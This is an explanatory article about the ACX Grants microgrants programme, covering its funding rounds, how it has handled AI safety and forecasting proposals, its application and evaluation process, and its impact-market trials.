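# ACX Grants as a source of funding for independent AI safety and forecasting work

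## What ACX Grants is and how far it funds AI safety and forecasting

ACX Grants is a programme of small, one-off grants that Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and writer, runs through his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Readers apply with charitable or scientific projects, and most winners receive between $5,000 and $50,000. The projects vary widely. Past grants have gone to a deworming drug, lawyers who sue factory farms and someone breeding beetles that can digest plastic. Two of the smaller fields the programme funds are AI safety and forecasting. AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at keeping advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm. Forecasting here covers both putting probabilities on future events and building markets and websites that gather such estimates.

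Alexander has completed three rounds. Each is named below by the year he announced its winners, though in later posts he calls the first group "the 2022 cohort".

| | 2021 round | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners announced | December 2021 | February 2024 | October 2025 |
| Applications | 656 | not given in the announcement | 654 |
| Grants | 38 | 33 | 42, of which 39 named |
| Total money | $1.55 million raised; listed grants add up to $1.65 million | listed grants add up to $1.31 million | $1 million expected; named grants add up to $1.65 million |
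| Median listed grant | $40,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| Alexander's own money | $250,000 | $250,000 planned | $200,000 planned |
| Who handled payments | Centre for Effective Altruism, and Alexander himself for some | Manifund | Manifund |

Most of the money comes from donors other than Alexander, and much of it arrives late. *ACX Grants Results* reported $1.3 million in outside contributions to the 2021 round and named Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, among the donors. Some donors raised their contributions at the last minute, which may be why the listed grants come to slightly more than the sum Alexander reported. Before the 2024 round, in *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, he expected to make 10 to 15 grants with only $320,000. He made 33, worth about four times that amount. In *ACX Grants Results 2025*, Alexander (2025) listed grants worth well over the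 $1 million he had told applicants to expect. If he contributed what he planned each time, he supplied between an eighth and a fifth of each round's funding.

In 2021 that share came from blog subscriptions, unsolicited gifts from rich readers and the sale of a blog post as an NFT (a digital certificate of ownership). Readers had also sent Alexander cryptocurrency or advised him to buy it, and some of it rose in value. By 2025, he told applicants, he had reinvested it in AI stocks, which also rose. He regards this as "unearned money" and estimated then that he could afford about five more rounds at the current rate. The 2025 call for applications also introduced a plan to take equity claims in some grantees that are or become companies and to put any proceeds into future rounds.

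Paying out the grants took a lot of work. In *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, his 2022 retrospective on the first round, Alexander describes PayPal fees, caps on wire transfers and a bank that sometimes told him a recipient's account did not exist. The Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good, then agreed to take over the payments. As a registered charity, the centre could not pay for politics or for purposes that were hard to explain to the government, so Alexander paid those grantees himself. He also could not both donate through the centre and choose the recipients, so he had to fund his own portion separately.

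Manifund, a charity spun off from the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, has administered ACX Grants since the 2024 round. It holds the funds, sends the money, maintains the website and, according to Alexander's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*, does most of the legal work. It does not pick the winners; by its own account, Alexander selected the 2025 grants and Manifund paid them out. Manifund does have close ties to ACX Grants. Manifold's founders won $20,000 in the 2021 round for proposing a new prediction market, and one of them, Austin Chen, led Manifund's work on the 2025 round and was also an evaluator.

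Alexander justified the programme in the 2021 call by arguing that governments and billionaires already fund the large, obvious opportunities. A person with a moderate amount of money may therefore do more good as a charity "angel investor", backing projects too small or too strange for big funders to notice. Some would achieve a limited goal on seed money, and others would produce early results that persuade a larger funder to step in. In the 2024 and 2025 calls he described a narrower aim. Charities that help people directly at scale, such as by handing out malaria nets, are hard to beat, so he looks for "novel ways to change complex systems" through technology, new institutions or targeted political change.

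### The policy on AI safety

AI safety fits that description, and Alexander's 2021 list of suitable projects included preparation for the advent of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Then the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supports AI safety and other work on the long-term future, offered to fund every good AI proposal the round received, and another donor offered to fund whatever the LTFF turned down. Alexander forwarded all applications related to AI, or to the effective altruist and rationalist communities, without considering them further. The LTFF had not made its decisions when he published his own, so the 2021 list of grants contains no AI safety project as such. The closest is a $5,000 grant to help a computer science student interested in existential risk travel to job interviews.

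In his retrospective, Alexander also reasoned that grant money is partly interchangeable between funders, and that in early 2022 AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) had several rich funders. Given equally excellent poverty and AI proposals, he thought he should fund the poverty work and leave the AI work to the LTFF. He was also wary of AI applicants who came to him, because he wondered why no experienced foundation had funded them if their projects were so good. He thought either the specialists had said no, in which case he doubted his standing to overrule them, or the applicants did not know the specialists existed.

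But in the same essay, Alexander reports that large foundations told him they lacked good projects more than they lacked money, and he thought this was truest in AI alignment. If so, a widely read blog can help the field by attracting applicants who would never have written to a foundation, even if someone else then funds them. The 2021 arrangement did this, but such an arrangement depends on a specialist funder with money to spare, and Alexander did not announce a comparable offer in later rounds.

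In the call for the 2024 round, he told applicants that he was hesitant to fund AI safety himself because he found such work difficult to judge and had potential conflicts of interest. He expected these proposals to end up on the round's impact market, where private investors pay for a project in the hope that a charity will buy them out if it succeeds. He said applicants could ignore that market if they liked, but explicitly excepted those working on AI safety. He acknowledged a worry that such a market might reward projects that risk severe harm, a particular danger in this field, and promised to screen those out beforehand.

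When he announced the winners, Alexander called this hesitation a "rule against AI alignment projects" and admitted that he had broken it twice. He gave $40,000 for participants in a workshop on AI safety theory and $59,000 to Apart Research, which trains and supports new alignment researchers. Both recipients are intermediaries. He said that if the workshop's organisers could pass the money on to promising projects, he would not have to work out which ones those were. This was much the same solution as in 2021, except that the money now came from the ACX pool. He had been unable to evaluate several other alignment proposals fully, and suggested that those applicants try a fast-grants programme at OpenAI with a deadline later that month. He also forwarded relevant applications, with permission, to foundations, wealthy individuals and venture capitalists.

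The 2025 call contains no warning about AI safety. Alexander named three evaluators for the field: Oliver Habryka, Sydney von Arx and Jake Mendel. Habryka had also judged AI proposals in 2021, for the LTFF. Alexander's outside consultants included two well-known AI safety researchers, Neel Nanda and Alex Turner. The 2025 round funded organisations and individual research projects, including a $15,000 project to train language models to report accurately on their own decision processes.

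Alexander gave no reason for the change in either the call or the announcement. Specialist evaluators make judgement less difficult, but conflicts of interest are harder to resolve. By 2025 he belonged to the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, and two of the five AI grants are closely related to that work. One pays for several thousand machine-written novels about AI behaving well, an idea he had suggested as a joke in a post for the group. The other supports a team that presents similar scenarios to European policymakers. When two of his evaluators won grants that year, he brought in an outside funder to share the cost, but he mentions no such arrangement for these two AI grants.

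### Where the money went

Actual grants may differ from stated policy, so the totals below add up the grants in the three announcements. They exclude anything the LTFF or the impact market paid for.

| Round | AI safety and AI policy | Part of that for policy, journalism and public awareness | Forecasting | All listed grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | none (passed to the LTFF) | none | $40,000 (2%) | $1,648,500 |
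| 2024 | $196,000 (15%) | $97,000 | $7,000 (0.5%) | $1,309,000 |
| 2025 | $165,000 (10%) | $95,000 | $80,000 (5%) | $1,645,000 |

Several of these grants could be classified differently. The 2024 AI figure includes $32,000 for an AI-focused journalism fellowship and $65,000 for Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group that worked on pandemics and charity tax as well as AI. Without them, the total falls to $99,000, which covers only the two exceptions to the rule. The 2025 AI figure includes $50,000 for research on political bias in chatbots. Defining safety strictly as preventing catastrophe would exclude that grant and reduce the total to $115,000. Projects that merely use AI, such as a tool for screening synthetic DNA orders, count towards neither field. The 2025 forecasting figure includes $50,000 for Sentinel, a team of forecasters that watches for emerging disasters and also plans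 responses to them. Three of the 2025 grants remain unnamed and could shift the shares a little.

On the broad count, AI received less in 2025, with three named evaluators and no stated rule, than in 2024, when Alexander was trying to avoid it. The order does not reverse when the journalism, policy and bias projects are excluded. The shift in policy therefore did not bring more money, but it did give a lone researcher with a technical project a real chance of a direct grant in 2025, after little hope of one in 2024. Over the two rounds, slightly more than half of the AI money paid for policy, journalism and public awareness.

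Alexander felt able to judge forecasting but not AI safety, yet in 2024 and 2025 forecasting received $87,000 and AI safety received $361,000. In 2021 he had treated forecasting infrastructure as a goal of his own and made four grants towards it. In the retrospective he described prediction markets as "something I'm plausibly an expert on", though he added that most of the few people who know more about them already worked as grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation.

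The small size of forecasting grants is probably part of the explanation. Seven of the eight forecasting grants across the three rounds were for $25,000 or less, and software for displaying market prices costs less than a policy organisation's staff. Alexander does not break down the applications by field, so it is impossible to tell whether forecasting applicants also fail more often. In addition to his own expertise, he drew on one specialist evaluator for forecasting in 2021 and two in 2025, Chen and Nuño Sempere. Sempere runs Sentinel, one of the grantees for which Alexander found an outside funder to share the cost.

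### The next round

In October 2025 Alexander expected the next round to begin in late 2026 or early 2027. The following spring, he gave the date as "provisionally next winter" in *Open Thread 428* and mentioned that he would spend part of 2026 evaluating proposals for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a larger funder associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn that has concentrated on AI in recent rounds. *Open Thread 450*, his weekly post from early September, has job advertisements and a reader survey but no grants round. No call for applications seems to have followed by early December 2026, so there are no terms yet. The 2025 call remains the best guide to what they might be, though Alexander has changed how he handles AI proposals in every round so far.

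Applicants in AI safety have had another option of similar size in the meantime. In *Open Thread 441*, Alexander advertised a $1 million round from grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety funding opportunities, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for projects that reduce existential risk from AI. The round's total is nearly three times what ACX Grants gave to AI in 2024 and 2025 combined. Manifund distributes this money too. According to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* page, individuals can apply without a legal entity, and the reviewers include Ryan Kidd, who heads the AI safety research programme MATS. The priority deadline was July 13, 2026, but late applications are welcome while funds last.

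## How to apply and how applications are judged

In July 2025 Alexander told ACX Grants applicants that the form should take 15 to 30 minutes, and that if an evaluator had questions, an email or call should take at most that long again. For comparison, Chen estimated in a 2022 reply on Astral Codex Ten that Manifold had spent about $3,000 worth of time navigating effective altruist funders.

### From the form to the money

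Volunteer experts read the shortlisted proposals, discuss them with the rest of the team and help settle a final list. In 2025, Alexander credited evaluators under nine headings, from biology to AI. About a hundred more people had offered to help, but he had no proposals that clearly matched their expertise. Alexander makes the final choice, but he has not published a scoring scheme or explained how he draws up the shortlist. An applicant should therefore write for a generalist reading hundreds of applications, as well as for a specialist who may see the proposal later.

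Judges other than Alexander will read the application forms. During the 2024 round, Alexander used Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 308* to ask applicants with extremely secret proposals to email him directly, and advised against having such proposals at all. One of his rules of thumb is that the more secrecy an applicant requests, the less likely the proposal is to contain anything worth stealing. He does make exceptions, and he has withheld details of several 2025 winners' projects.

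The 2025 deadline was August 15, and Alexander aimed to choose winners by October 1 and pay them by November 1. By the time of Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 401*, he was running slightly late and hoped to email winners that week and announce them in mid-October. Winners have to confirm that they still want the money. Two of the 42 had not replied when Alexander published the list, and he said he would withdraw their grants if he heard nothing by November 1.

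Manifund sends the money, probably by bank wire. Alexander believes that a grant counts as ordinary taxable income for an individual in the US, and that a registered non-profit keeps its usual exemption. He tells everyone to ask an accountant, especially people outside the US. Grantees may get a progress form every few years, which should take 15 to 30 minutes to fill in.

### Equity and publicity

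For the 2025 round, Alexander planned to replace some grants to startups with SAFEs (simple agreements for future equity), which ACX Grants would hold as an institution. Under a SAFE, an investor pays now and receives shares when the company next raises money at a set price, often with a cap on the valuation used to calculate the investor's shares. With a $5 million cap, for example, $50,000 would typically buy about 1% of the company, before counting the new investors' shares. Some other grantees would sign a convertible grant, which gives the programme an equity claim only if the project later becomes a startup.

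Scott Alexander had not settled the details of the equity terms when he opened the round, but he promised that they would be fairly standard and err in the grantee's favour, and that grantees could read the agreement before signing. Grantees can opt out if they have a good reason, and he accepts "I'm not savvy enough to know what this means" as one. He also promised to keep choosing projects for their charitable value. When he announced the winners, he did not mention how many had accepted equity terms.

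Shortly before the call, in his post on open questions, Alexander had doubted that anyone could write a contract for equity in a company that did not yet exist, and worried that owning part of one company would make it awkward to fund its competitors. Several readers who replied on Astral Codex Ten shared the second concern, and one suggested loans, since a lender cares mainly about repayment. A self-described venture capitalist favoured investing, arguing that incorporating and dividing up ownership takes commitment, and that many ACX projects had died because the recipient lost interest. That may be so, but judging commitment this way would count against a lone researcher who has no use for a company.

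Several past grantees told Alexander that the recognition had helped them more than the cash. He offers winners blog mentions, introductions, and meetups with other grantees. They can also pitch guest posts, though he warns that he almost never runs them. By October 2025 he had compiled a directory of people offering services such as accounting and consulting. Anyone who wants only these benefits can apply for $1. Alexander expected such grants to make up no more than a tenth of the round and thought they might be harder to win than $5,000 grants, because he could easily give out so many free endorsements that they would mean nothing.

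### What the evaluators' agreement shows

In 2021 Alexander had to compare proposals such as $60,000 for computer simulations of possible antibiotics and $60,000 for a professor's research on gender norms. He tried to estimate the expected benefit, but for all he knew, the chance that the simulations would lead to a new antibiotic was 10% or 0.00001%. Those figures differ by a factor of a million, so he could not use such estimates to rank the proposals.

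Scott Alexander asked experts to help judge applications. Some came from the effective altruism movement, but for biology he had to put together his own panel of five: an ex-girlfriend who worked in biotech, two of her friends, a regular commenter on the blog and someone he had met at a party. The panelists' ratings correlated with one another at r = 0.55, and his own guesses correlated with theirs at 0.15.

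A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for, which is about 30% between two evaluators and about 2% between Alexander and an evaluator. An average of five ratings is more reliable than a single rating. If each rating combines a shared judgement with independent error, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average as 5 × 0.55 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.55), or about 0.86, so a second panel of the same kind would produce very similar averages.

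Their agreement does not show that the panel's judgement was right. If all five had favoured famous laboratories, they would have agreed just as well, and three of them came from one circle of friends. Alexander does not report how many proposals they rated or whether they conferred first. The low figure for his own guesses means that he would have chosen different projects, not necessarily worse ones. The members' knowledge is better evidence for the panel. The one he had met at a party sent detailed comments, for example that a particular obscure immune cell would cause an unexpected side effect, or that a little-known laboratory in Kazakhstan had already studied the same problem. Testing the panel's accuracy would require comparing its ratings with later results, and there were none when he wrote.

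Three proposals received both the highest rating and the lowest. Some of these splits were scientific disagreements, but in others the evaluators agreed about what the work would make possible. One evaluator was excited by what a proposal would let people do with viruses, while another pointed out that it would also enable bioterrorism. Averaging the ratings would give such a proposal about the same score as one that everybody found mediocre.

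The panel could also miss things outside biology. It had recommended one project as scientifically sound. Alexander then mentioned the project to a friend, Misha, who invested his own money in startups. Misha asked why the team needed ACX money when a generous incubator had backed it a few years before. An impressive executive had also disappeared from the team's recent reports. Misha guessed that something had gone wrong and the incubator had lost faith. Alexander does not record whether this was true, but he added Misha to the evaluation team.

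### Sizes, other funders and reputations

Alexander also had to decide how much to give each good proposal. Many applicants in 2021 asked for $50,000 to $100,000 because he had named that as his usual maximum. Some needed more, and others expected him to bargain them down. He reasoned that a dozen projects were very unlikely to make equally good use of an extra dollar, so giving each of them $50,000 was probably a mistake, but he rarely knew enough to do better. Finally, he cut the five or six grants he thought weakest, which he had included partly to feel that he was helping many causes. He gave their money to the deworming drug, which most evaluators considered the most promising project.

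He also had to guess whether someone else would fund a project, and sometimes asked a large foundation whether it had seen the application and what it thought. AI safety applicants can expect the question of other funding to come up, because their field has specialist funders. Those funders may be less independent of one another than they seem. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) mentions employees of the leading AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation, Tallinn and the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz, and suspects that much of this money depends on the value of AI companies.

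Alexander was tempted to rely on other people's approval. Some applicants said that Patrick Collison, the billionaire co-founder of the payments company Stripe, had paid for part of their work and wanted them to raise the rest elsewhere. Alexander tried to judge these proposals independently, but admitted that they went to the top of the pile. Several biology projects had George Church, a prominent Harvard geneticist, as an adviser. This impressed Alexander until an evaluator who had worked for Church explained that Church has a huge number of students and is bad at saying no.

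Applicants then began asking Alexander for grants of any size so that they could tell richer funders he supported them. If one funder studies a project, a second trusts the first, and a third trusts them both, a fourth sees three endorsements even though only one person has examined the work. Any mistake that person made then looks well supported. Alexander's only remedy was to put extra work into some grants and publish a long essay arguing that people should put little trust in him.

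Alexander argued that a grantmaker who funds only prestigious people with prestigious backers adds little, since a rock with that rule written on it would do as well. One reader on Astral Codex Ten applied this standard to the gender norms grant, which had gone to an established academic who, according to the reader, already had money from the economist Tyler Cowen. Alexander's essay contains a partial defence, which is that if every funder avoids the obvious candidates, nobody funds them.

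### Rejections and conflicts of interest

Alexander said that many of the 612 applicants he rejected in 2025 had great ideas. Sometimes his team could not examine a proposal deeply enough to feel comfortable, faced a complicated conflict of interest, or lacked the money. Other proposals were good but did not suit his approach to grantmaking. He did not say how many rejections each reason accounted for, so an applicant can infer little about the quality of an idea from its rejection.

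A reader of Astral Codex Ten who had judged other grant programmes recalled that about 5% of applications were great and another 10% were good. ACX Grants funded 6.4% of its applications in 2025. If their quality was similar, more than half of the great or good ones did not get a grant.

Rejected applicants may still get funding elsewhere. In 2021 Alexander included a checkbox that let him forward proposals to non-profits and rich people he knew, and he strongly recommended ticking it. In 2025 he invited venture capitalists and charities to register their interests, and was still showing them a few projects after announcing the winners.

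Conflicts of interest are common because Alexander's applicants, evaluators and friends overlap. In 2021 he told one applicant that he could not judge their proposal because the two of them were dating, though the applicant replied that they no longer were. Two evaluators, Sempere and Misha Gurevich, won grants in 2025. Gurevich is a friend of Alexander's, and his team received $50,000 to manufacture germ-killing ultraviolet lamps. Alexander disclosed both conflicts and shared the cost of each grant with an outside funder.

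Sharing the cost limits how much of the pool goes to insiders but does not make the decision independent. He did not say how large the outside share was or who had judged the two proposals. Chen was the only forecasting specialist left on the published list with Sempere excluded.

### Writing a stronger proposal

Alexander found most applicants terrible at writing proposals. One typical application spent five paragraphs explaining that depression was serious and a sentence or two on a possible web app. Another proposed a network to encourage talented people, without explaining how to find them, why they would join or what the network would do. Some applicants described an organisation that did not exist and that they did not intend to found. He thinks many of them had forgotten that, for donations to help a cause succeed, somebody has to take the money and do something specific with it.

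The two proposals below are invented for illustration, including the pilot results and the budget. This is the weak one:

> AI could cause catastrophic harm, and experts worry that safety tests are not keeping up. We cannot trust AI systems without reliable tests. We will build a network of talented researchers to improve how the community evaluates AI. We request $50,000.

A stronger version might read:

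> Many AI safety tests use one language model to grade another's answers. I want to find out how often the grade changes when I reword an answer without changing its meaning. In a pilot with 60 answers, nine grades changed. I will take 400 answers from four public tests, reword each one twice and run three grading models on all of them. Two paid raters will check that the meaning stays the same. I will do the rest myself, using the pilot code linked here, and publish the data within four months. I need $12,000: $9,500 for ten weeks of half-time work, $2,000 for the raters and $500 for model use. With $4,000 I could cover one test. I have also applied to the LTFF and expect a decision in March.

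The second version has a plan and someone to carry it out. The evaluator can see from it what a smaller grant would buy and which other funder to ask. This version also follows a scientist's advice on Astral Codex Ten that applicants make the "knowledge gap" so explicit that someone reading ten proposals in a day cannot miss it. An evaluator could still object that unstable grading matters less than whether the tests measure anything dangerous.

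A pilot may be the most persuasive part of an application. One reader argued that a small grant backs a person more than a cause, so applicants should show that they have already achieved something relevant. Showing earlier work seems to have helped Markus Englund, who won $50,000 in 2025 for software that detects fabricated data. Alexander often sees such proposals and does not always expect much from them, but Englund had already built the tool, scanned 92 papers and found irregularities in five.

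Polished presentation seems to matter less to ACX Grants than to venture capitalists. A founder of Tornyol, a French anti-mosquito drone company that won an earlier grant, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that venture capitalists favour good slides and an American address, while ACX Grants seemed to favour obsession with a problem. The founder's gratitude may make this account too favourable.

Applicants can reuse a clear plan with other funders. For example, Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, an application page for a platform that connects funders with projects, requires applicants to describe their current work, their plans for the funding, the people involved and the logistics.

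### Whether to run a similar programme

Someone thinking of copying ACX Grants could instead give the money to an established charity. Alexander cites the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that about $5,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation saves a life. At that rate, the $1.5 million in the 2021 round could have saved 300 people, and spending it on a programme half as effective would in a sense mean 150 more deaths. He admits that he funded some projects because they were cool or suited his politics, and that these probably do less good than the same donation to the charity would.

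He argues for a new programme on the grounds that its founder may attract proposals that foundations never receive, or donors who would not trust a foundation. The founder might also judge proposals better, though he finds this harder to believe because foundations employ experienced professionals. He suggests that even someone worse than them overall could have a comparative advantage in a familiar field. A reader on Astral Codex Ten replied that comparative advantage matters only when people cannot exchange their resources, and that because money is easy to hand over, a donor should give it to whoever would use it best. This objection seems right about judging proposals, but it does not affect the first argument, because a blogger cannot transfer an audience to a foundation.

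A reader who had judged other grant programmes doubted that foundations lack good projects. This reader argued that funders have a reason to claim a shortage, because they look more selective when more people apply. If 7% of 1,000 applications are good and each needs $50,000, funding them all takes $3.5 million. That would strain the budget of a programme the size of ACX Grants, but much less so that of a large foundation.

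Readers also disagreed with Alexander about how much evaluation to do. One suggested drawing lots among all the proposals that were good enough. Another thought that a panel of experts would choose what foundations already choose, and that Alexander's own view was the one thing they could not copy. The correlation of 0.15 suggests that his view was different, but not that it was better. A professional grants administrator recommended requiring an itemised budget, replacing one broad question with several specific ones that have word limits, and announcing in advance what the programme will not fund.

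Alexander concluded that giving to existing charities is usually right, but that people with a real advantage and the will to work hard should try running a grants programme. He would also encourage people who are undecided, because the potential upside is very high and the downside is limited. The downside is less certain to be limited in AI safety. A scientist who replied to him wanted funders of basic research to accept more failures, but warned that a failed AI project could do harm in a way that a failed drug search does not.

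Scott Alexander, who runs ACX Grants, does not recommend running a grants program for fun. By the end of his first round, he was planning an impact market so that he would not have to judge proposals himself.

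## How the impact market funds a project and what the trials showed

A grantmaker normally guesses which projects will work and decides what a success would be worth. An impact market leaves the guessing to investors. A founder funds a project by selling impact certificates, which are shares in the credit for it. If the project succeeds, a retroactive funder such as a foundation can buy the certificates from whoever holds them, including the founder if he kept some. If it fails, the certificates are worthless and the investors lose their money. In Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets*, Alexander compares this to venture capital, with the foundation in the role of the company that eventually buys a startup.

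### How much a success is worth

For the 2024 round, Alexander set out a pricing rule. The retroactive funder works out what grant it would have made in advance and divides that by the chance of success it would have given the project:

price = advance grant ÷ probability of success

In Alexander's example, the LTFF would give $20,000 to a proposed AI safety conference that it thinks has a 50% chance of going well. If an investor funds the conference instead and it goes well, the LTFF pays $20,000 ÷ 0.5 = $40,000 for the certificate. Over many such conferences, the LTFF pays twice as much half as often, so it spends the same as it would have on grants but never pays for a failure.

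An investor who puts up the $20,000 and agrees with the LTFF that the project has a 50% chance of success expects 0.5 × $40,000 = $20,000 back, which only breaks even. If the true chance is 80%, the expected payment is $32,000. In general, each dollar invested returns q ÷ p dollars on average, where q is the true probability of success and p is the funder's estimate. The investor profits on average only if the funder was too pessimistic or the founder sold too cheaply, and has to wait about a year to find out.

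The rule is awkward to apply to a project the funder turned down, because the advance grant was zero. Alexander gave a different example when he launched the 2024 market on Astral Codex Ten. He imagines rejecting a $50,000 proposal to lobby for an animal rights law in Norway because he thinks the lobbying will fail. Two investors pay $25,000 each, and the law passes. An animal charity decides that it would have spent up to $75,000 to get such a law, so it pays the investors that amount, or $37,500 each.

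Here the price depends on the most the charity would have paid, not on the grant the project needed. This matters for cheap projects. If a project costs $1,000, is almost certain to work and is worth $10,000 to a foundation, a foundation that makes an ordinary grant keeps the $9,000 difference, while one that buys at full value gives it to investors. Alexander had first pick of the 2024 proposals, so he had presumably funded most of the obvious bargains already. Even so, investors could not be sure how a funder would calculate the price.

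### The 2023 forecasting trial

Alexander wanted a cheap test before he used the idea in a full round. In Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants*, he offered to spend $20,000 on certificates for forecasting projects after September 1, 2023. For legal reasons, he and Manifold admitted only accredited investors, which in the US roughly means people with over $1 million in wealth or $200,000 in yearly income. He warned that investors would lose money on average if together they invested more than $20,000. An anonymous donor then offered another $20,000, which Alexander said on Astral Codex Ten he would use only if he found enough good projects to buy.

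Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. Five judges, including Alexander and Chen, valued each one in the autumn, and Alexander agreed to pay the median, the middle of the five figures. By that measure the 18 projects were worth $21,125, and only one had made money for its investors. Alexander and Chen then decided to overpay for two they especially liked, which raised the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three. Alexander's results on Astral Codex Ten give enough detail to compare prices for four of the five projects the judges rated highest:

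| Project | Value of the whole project at the investors' price | Final price | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality course at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 | $25.00 |
| OPTIC, a student forecasting tournament | about $5,000 | $9,200 | $1.84 |
| Manifolio, a tool for sizing bets | about $5,330 | $9,200 | $1.73 |
| Study of forecasts of long-term effects | about $3,000 | $2,000 | $0.67 |

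OPTIC shows how a payout works. Three students ran a pilot tournament that attracted 31 competitors. One of the students, Saul Munn, had kept 22% of the certificates, and an investor named Domenic Denicola had bought 66% for $3,306. At a final price of $9,200, Denicola received $6,072 and Munn received $2,024. Two other investors shared the remaining $1,104.

Denicola's profit depended on the organisers' generosity in overpaying for two projects, OPTIC and Manifolio. The judges' medians for the pair totalled only about $8,400, less than the roughly $10,330 at which investors had valued them. Chen also invested in Manifolio, judged it and helped pay for it. Alexander allowed this because it was a test and Chen was still giving money away on balance.

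Investors as a group did worse than the totals suggest, because part of the $31,125 went to founders who had kept certificates. Munn and Manifolio's founder together received $4,324, which leaves at most $26,801 for investors, a loss of at least 19%. Some investors did not mind the loss. Denicola wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he normally gives almost nothing to charity and that the chance to use his own judgement had attracted him. He also advised OPTIC and found it a speaker from Google.

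#### Prices set too low and too high

Max Morawski, who taught at the University of Maryland, planned workshops on rationality and effective altruism and expected about ten students. He sold the whole project to one investor for $300. Sixty students came, and the judges valued the course at $7,500, all of which went to the investor. The market had funded a project that did far better than anyone expected, but Morawski received nothing beyond the original $300. Alexander invited him to ask for help with his other expenses.

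The founder of the Base Rate Times, a website that presents prediction markets in the style of a newspaper, valued it at $20,000, and nobody invested. He built it without an investor, using his own money. The judges later valued it at $6,000, but the trial paid only for projects that had raised money. Alexander counted this against the market, since in an ordinary round the founder could have asked for his costs and received them. An investor who replied to him blamed the founder's price, and said that in a real market someone who had paid for his own project could still sell it at the end. Chen agreed that he should have made the site eligible.

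#### Guessing what the judges want

The largest investment, $8,000, went to subsidies for real-money prediction markets on Polymarket. The project did what it promised, but the judges could not see what it added to the many markets already there, and felt they already had good data on how real-money markets compare with play-money ones. The investors, whose role is to find information the funder lacks, had failed to anticipate that the funder already had this data.

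One reader suggested that funders publish a short first impression of every project. Alexander replied that, with hundreds of applications, this would take longer than judging them the usual way. He hoped instead for a market with many buyers, so that a project one funder disliked might suit another. Chen had a simpler explanation for the Polymarket investment, which was that $7,400 of the $8,000 came from a member of the founder's family. If so, that investment, the biggest apparent mistake in the trial, is weak evidence of how outside investors choose.

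#### Judging before the results are in

Devansh Mehta was building his own impact market, for investigative journalism in India, using blockchain technology. Four of the five judges recommended relatively small sums for his project, and the median across all five was $1,000. The fifth judge, Marcus Abramovitch, then the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, recommended $50,000, more than twice the total of the median recommendations for all 18 projects. He estimated a 5% to 10% chance that Mehta's work would be worth over $1 million.

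In an open market, Abramovitch could have bought the certificates at his own price, because a sale needs only one buyer. Using a median prevents this, and so rules out the sort of unpopular bet that Alexander hoped the market would allow. The judges also still had to predict the future, because the project was unfinished. Alexander thought he had failed Mehta and offered a choice between $1,000 immediately and a later sale at whatever the finished project turned out to be worth, from nothing up to $10,000.

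The Maryland course raised the same difficulty. Alexander sketched a calculation that valued it at $100,000 if a few students went on to give money or do useful work, but after six months nobody could know whether they would. Chen, who dissented on this project, thought it fell outside forecasting. Several readers found it suspicious that a panel of rationalists had picked a course in rationalism as the best investment. Alexander replied that he was rewarding the turnout, which was far higher than he would have predicted.

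#### Why Alexander gave it 4 out of 10

The trial worked in the sense that projects got money, some of them were good, and nobody found a loophole that drained the budget. Alexander still scored it 4 out of 10, partly because he and Chen had disagreed with many of the investors' choices, when an impact market is meant to fund what the final buyers will consider good. He also thought the market was in many ways fake because it had a single buyer, a fixed sale date after six months, and a budget that would stay small however well the projects did.

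Chen gave it 6. An investor who had raised $85 million for his own companies gave it 9, although his $2,000 stake had shrunk to $1,489. He argued that Alexander had paid $31,000 for $31,000 worth of results without taking any risk, and that bad investments don't matter as long as the good projects get funded. That fairly describes the funder's side, but the market depends on investors who are willing to lose money, and we can't tell from the trial how many would return for a second round.

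Alexander himself raised a more serious doubt in the replies. He thought most of the 18 projects would have happened without the market, funded by ordinary grants. If he is right, the market mainly changed who bore the risk and who got paid.

### The 2024 market

The second trial was larger and less controlled. Applicants Alexander had turned down for direct grants could list their projects on Manifund. He thought AI safety and effective altruist community-building proposals were especially likely to end up there. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the round had received 351 proposals. About 140 of the rejected applicants were interested and eligible, but only 44 had completed the paperwork when the market opened in March 2024.

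Five possible buyers had signed up: the LTFF, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, the Animal Welfare Fund and the next round of ACX Grants. *Retro funder profile & Manifund team recs* (Munn, 2024) puts their combined spending at very roughly $5 million to $33 million a year. None of them set money aside for certificates, so certificates had to compete with new applications. A given project might also suit only one or two of the five.

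Anyone could invest this time, wealthy or not, but all payouts would stay in accounts that investors could use only for other charitable projects. This restriction avoided the rules on selling securities. The original investment counted as a tax-deductible donation. Alexander said he would not buy any certificate he valued at less than half its starting price, because he did not want to handle many tiny purchases. A project that achieved 40% of what investors had paid for could therefore return nothing to them.

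#### Projects that might do harm

Impact markets can encourage investors to fund dangerous projects, because a certificate can't be worth less than zero. Investors profit if the project does good, but lose only their investment if it does harm. Suppose a project costs $20,000. It has a 50% chance of doing good that a funder would buy for $60,000, and a 50% chance of doing harm that the same funder would have paid $100,000 to prevent. On average it does $20,000 more harm than good, even before counting its cost. An investor can still expect to receive $30,000, for a profit of $10,000, whereas a grantmaker who considered both outcomes would refuse to fund it.

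Alexander considered this especially serious in AI safety and community building, which is why the organisers had kept both out of earlier markets. For 2024, he planned to screen projects in advance and to encourage retroactive funders not to reward a project that could have done serious harm, even if it had turned out well.

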